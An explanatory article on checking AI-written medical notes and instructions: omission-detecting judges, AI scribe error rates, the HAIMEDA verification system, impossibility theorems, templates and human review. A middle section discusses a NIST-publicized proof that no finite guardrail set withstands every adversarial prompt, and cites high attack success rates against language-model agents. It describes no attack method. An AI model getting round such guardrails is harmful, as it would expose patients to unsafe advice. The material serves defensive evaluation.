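Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning. A judge from another model family did somewhat better, flagging about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The transcript contained every one of these omitted facts. In the illustration, the clinician's note doesn't include the warning about cold remedies, so even a perfect list of the note's facts would not include it.

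Clinicians also disagree about which facts a text has to contain. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed suspected omissions in hospital summaries, 250 flagged by the OmitEHR system and 250 by a model judge. They disagreed about 28% of the omissions OmitEHR flagged. Both confirmed 28.4% of them, compared with 6.8% of those flagged by the model judge.

Disagreement between clinicians affects statistical guarantees too. *CARE* (2026) uses calibrated thresholds to flag both invented and missing content. On one set of consultations, it left an average of 6.7% of omissions unflagged by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. The clinicians agreed more closely about invented content. By their labels, 9% to 11% of 46 documents had at least one unflagged invented sentence.

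For finished products, the measured error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which write notes from what doctor and patient say. Two language models confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the products described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls. When the researchers replaced the strict review instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that a model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a failure. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor publishes the instructions its reviewers followed.

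### A system with a formal guarantee for its inputs

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, apply formal methods to the part of the task that suits them. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the language model writes a chapter, a program checks whether it has enough information. For a description of the damage, one rule is

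(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party involved)

If the serial number is missing, the left half of the rule fails, but the right half can still satisfy the rule. The program checks such rules with a tableau, a method that splits a formula into cases until each one is clearly true or false. The method is sound and complete for these rules, so this part of the system carries a formal guarantee. The guarantee covers whether the inputs satisfy the rules, not whether they are true, so a wrong serial number would still satisfy the left half.

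No such guarantee covers the text the model then writes. HAIMEDA checks dates, numbers and identifiers against the source by pattern matching, and compares whole statements with it using several similarity scores. Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests on each component.

| What HAIMEDA checks | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | logical rules | – | 100% |
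| Dates, numbers, identifiers | pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The 83% shows that a deterministic check can still be unsound. Comparing two serial numbers is exact, but the program first has to find them in the text, and its patterns miss some ways of writing them.

In a small trial, one expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. Writing took half as long with the system, but final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%.

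### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some limits on verification are mathematical. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

A short argument shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "take 10 g of paracetamol". For any program P and input x, we could write this new program:

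```
run P on x and discard what it prints
print "take 10 g of paracetamol"
```

It prints the dangerous advice if and only if P eventually stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, as Anthropic's project did, and a checker may return "unknown" in hard cases. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finished instruction, because that is a fixed text rather than a program. Checking that its dose is at most 1 g, or that it contains a required warning, takes a fraction of a second. These rules are decidable, meaning that some procedure always stops with the right answer. It is hard to check whether advice is safe for a particular patient because nobody has turned that requirement into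 such a rule.

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicized a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, an input designed to make a model break its rules.

The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, the proof uses this statement:

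every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Suppose a checker could confirm a true statement of the form "no program shorter than n bits outputs x" for some large n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until the checker accepted one for that n, and print x. This program only needs to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and some fixed instructions. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements of this form that the checker can never confirm.

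However, these statements are about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, whereas a guardrail only has to decide whether to block it. The proof doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets through, and a simple guardrail can stop them all. Suppose the hospital's chatbot accepts only four fixed questions, which pharmacists have checked, and blocks all other input. The chatbot would not be very useful, and there would still be facts about program length that the guardrail couldn't prove, but no adversarial prompt would reach the model.

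Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the right decision for each one could exist in principle, but nobody could build or check it.

NIST's practical advice is still good. It recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and designing systems to limit damage and recover quickly. The best reason to follow it is the long record of successful attacks. For example, Vassilev cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues for near-perfect success rates against language-model agents.

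### Restricting what the model may write

If a program can't verify free text, the hospital can limit what the model can write. In the strictest version, pharmacists write the sentences and ordinary code fills in the dose and interval from a checked record. A template with five optional warnings has only 2⁵ = 32 versions, so the pharmacists can read them all before the template is used. They can also make "Do not take other medicines that contain paracetamol" a fixed part of every paracetamol instruction, so the model can't leave it out.

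Someone has to write and maintain the templates. Unusual cases don't fit them, so people have to write the instructions for those cases, as they did for the prescriptions that Amazon Pharmacy's rules blocked.

A restricted vocabulary leaves more freedom. Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry uses for maintenance manuals, has a dictionary of approved words that mostly have one meaning each. For example, "follow" means "come after", so a writer has to use "obey" for instructions. Programs can check the words and sentence length. These restrictions reduce misunderstanding, but they don't make a statement true. "Take 10 g every 6 hours" would satisfy almost any restricted vocabulary, even if the dose is wrong. Writers also need training, and the approved words may not cover what a patient asks.

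The model can also choose a passage from an approved leaflet and have ordinary code copy it, which guarantees that the patient sees the approved words. But the model may choose the adult dose for a child, or a passage whose exception is in the next paragraph. Text written for professionals can also be hard for patients to understand.

Links to sources can make it easier for experts to review new text, such as a risk analysis for a medical device. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose that each generated statement carry its source evidence, its assumptions and a record of the expert's decision. They have not yet tested the proposal. Updating the links whenever the device changes would also take work.

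The system can also abstain and send doubtful texts to a person, as it does with rejected drug orders. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes a day, of which 150 omit something important. If the single-prompt check worked as well there as in the omission study, it would send about 55 of those notes and 53 complete ones to a reviewer. The other 95 notes with omissions would pass without review. The hospital could lower the threshold to catch more omissions, but reviewers would then read many more complete notes.

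### How well people catch the errors

All these methods leave some work to human reviewers, who also miss many errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians each edited 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, they left two-thirds of the faulty replies uncorrected. Only one physician corrected all four, and 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

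If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss two-thirds of those, about 3.3% of the replies that reach patients are wrong. The rate could be higher in routine work, since reviewers who rarely see an error may read less carefully. But Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. People may therefore be most useful for finding omissions, where model judges are weakest.

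A wrong suggestion can also mislead experts who would otherwise have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience protected them only partly. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

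Review can also use up the time the model saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. A hospital therefore can't assume that all doctors check notes equally thoroughly before signing them.

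Hospitals can measure how well their reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into test cases, as Biro and colleagues did. For the fields where errors are most dangerous, they can also have reviewers enter their own answer before seeing the model's. In the illustration, the pharmacist would read the note and enter the dose, and a program would then compare it with the model's. A wrong suggestion couldn't influence the pharmacist, but the hospital would save little or no time on those fields.
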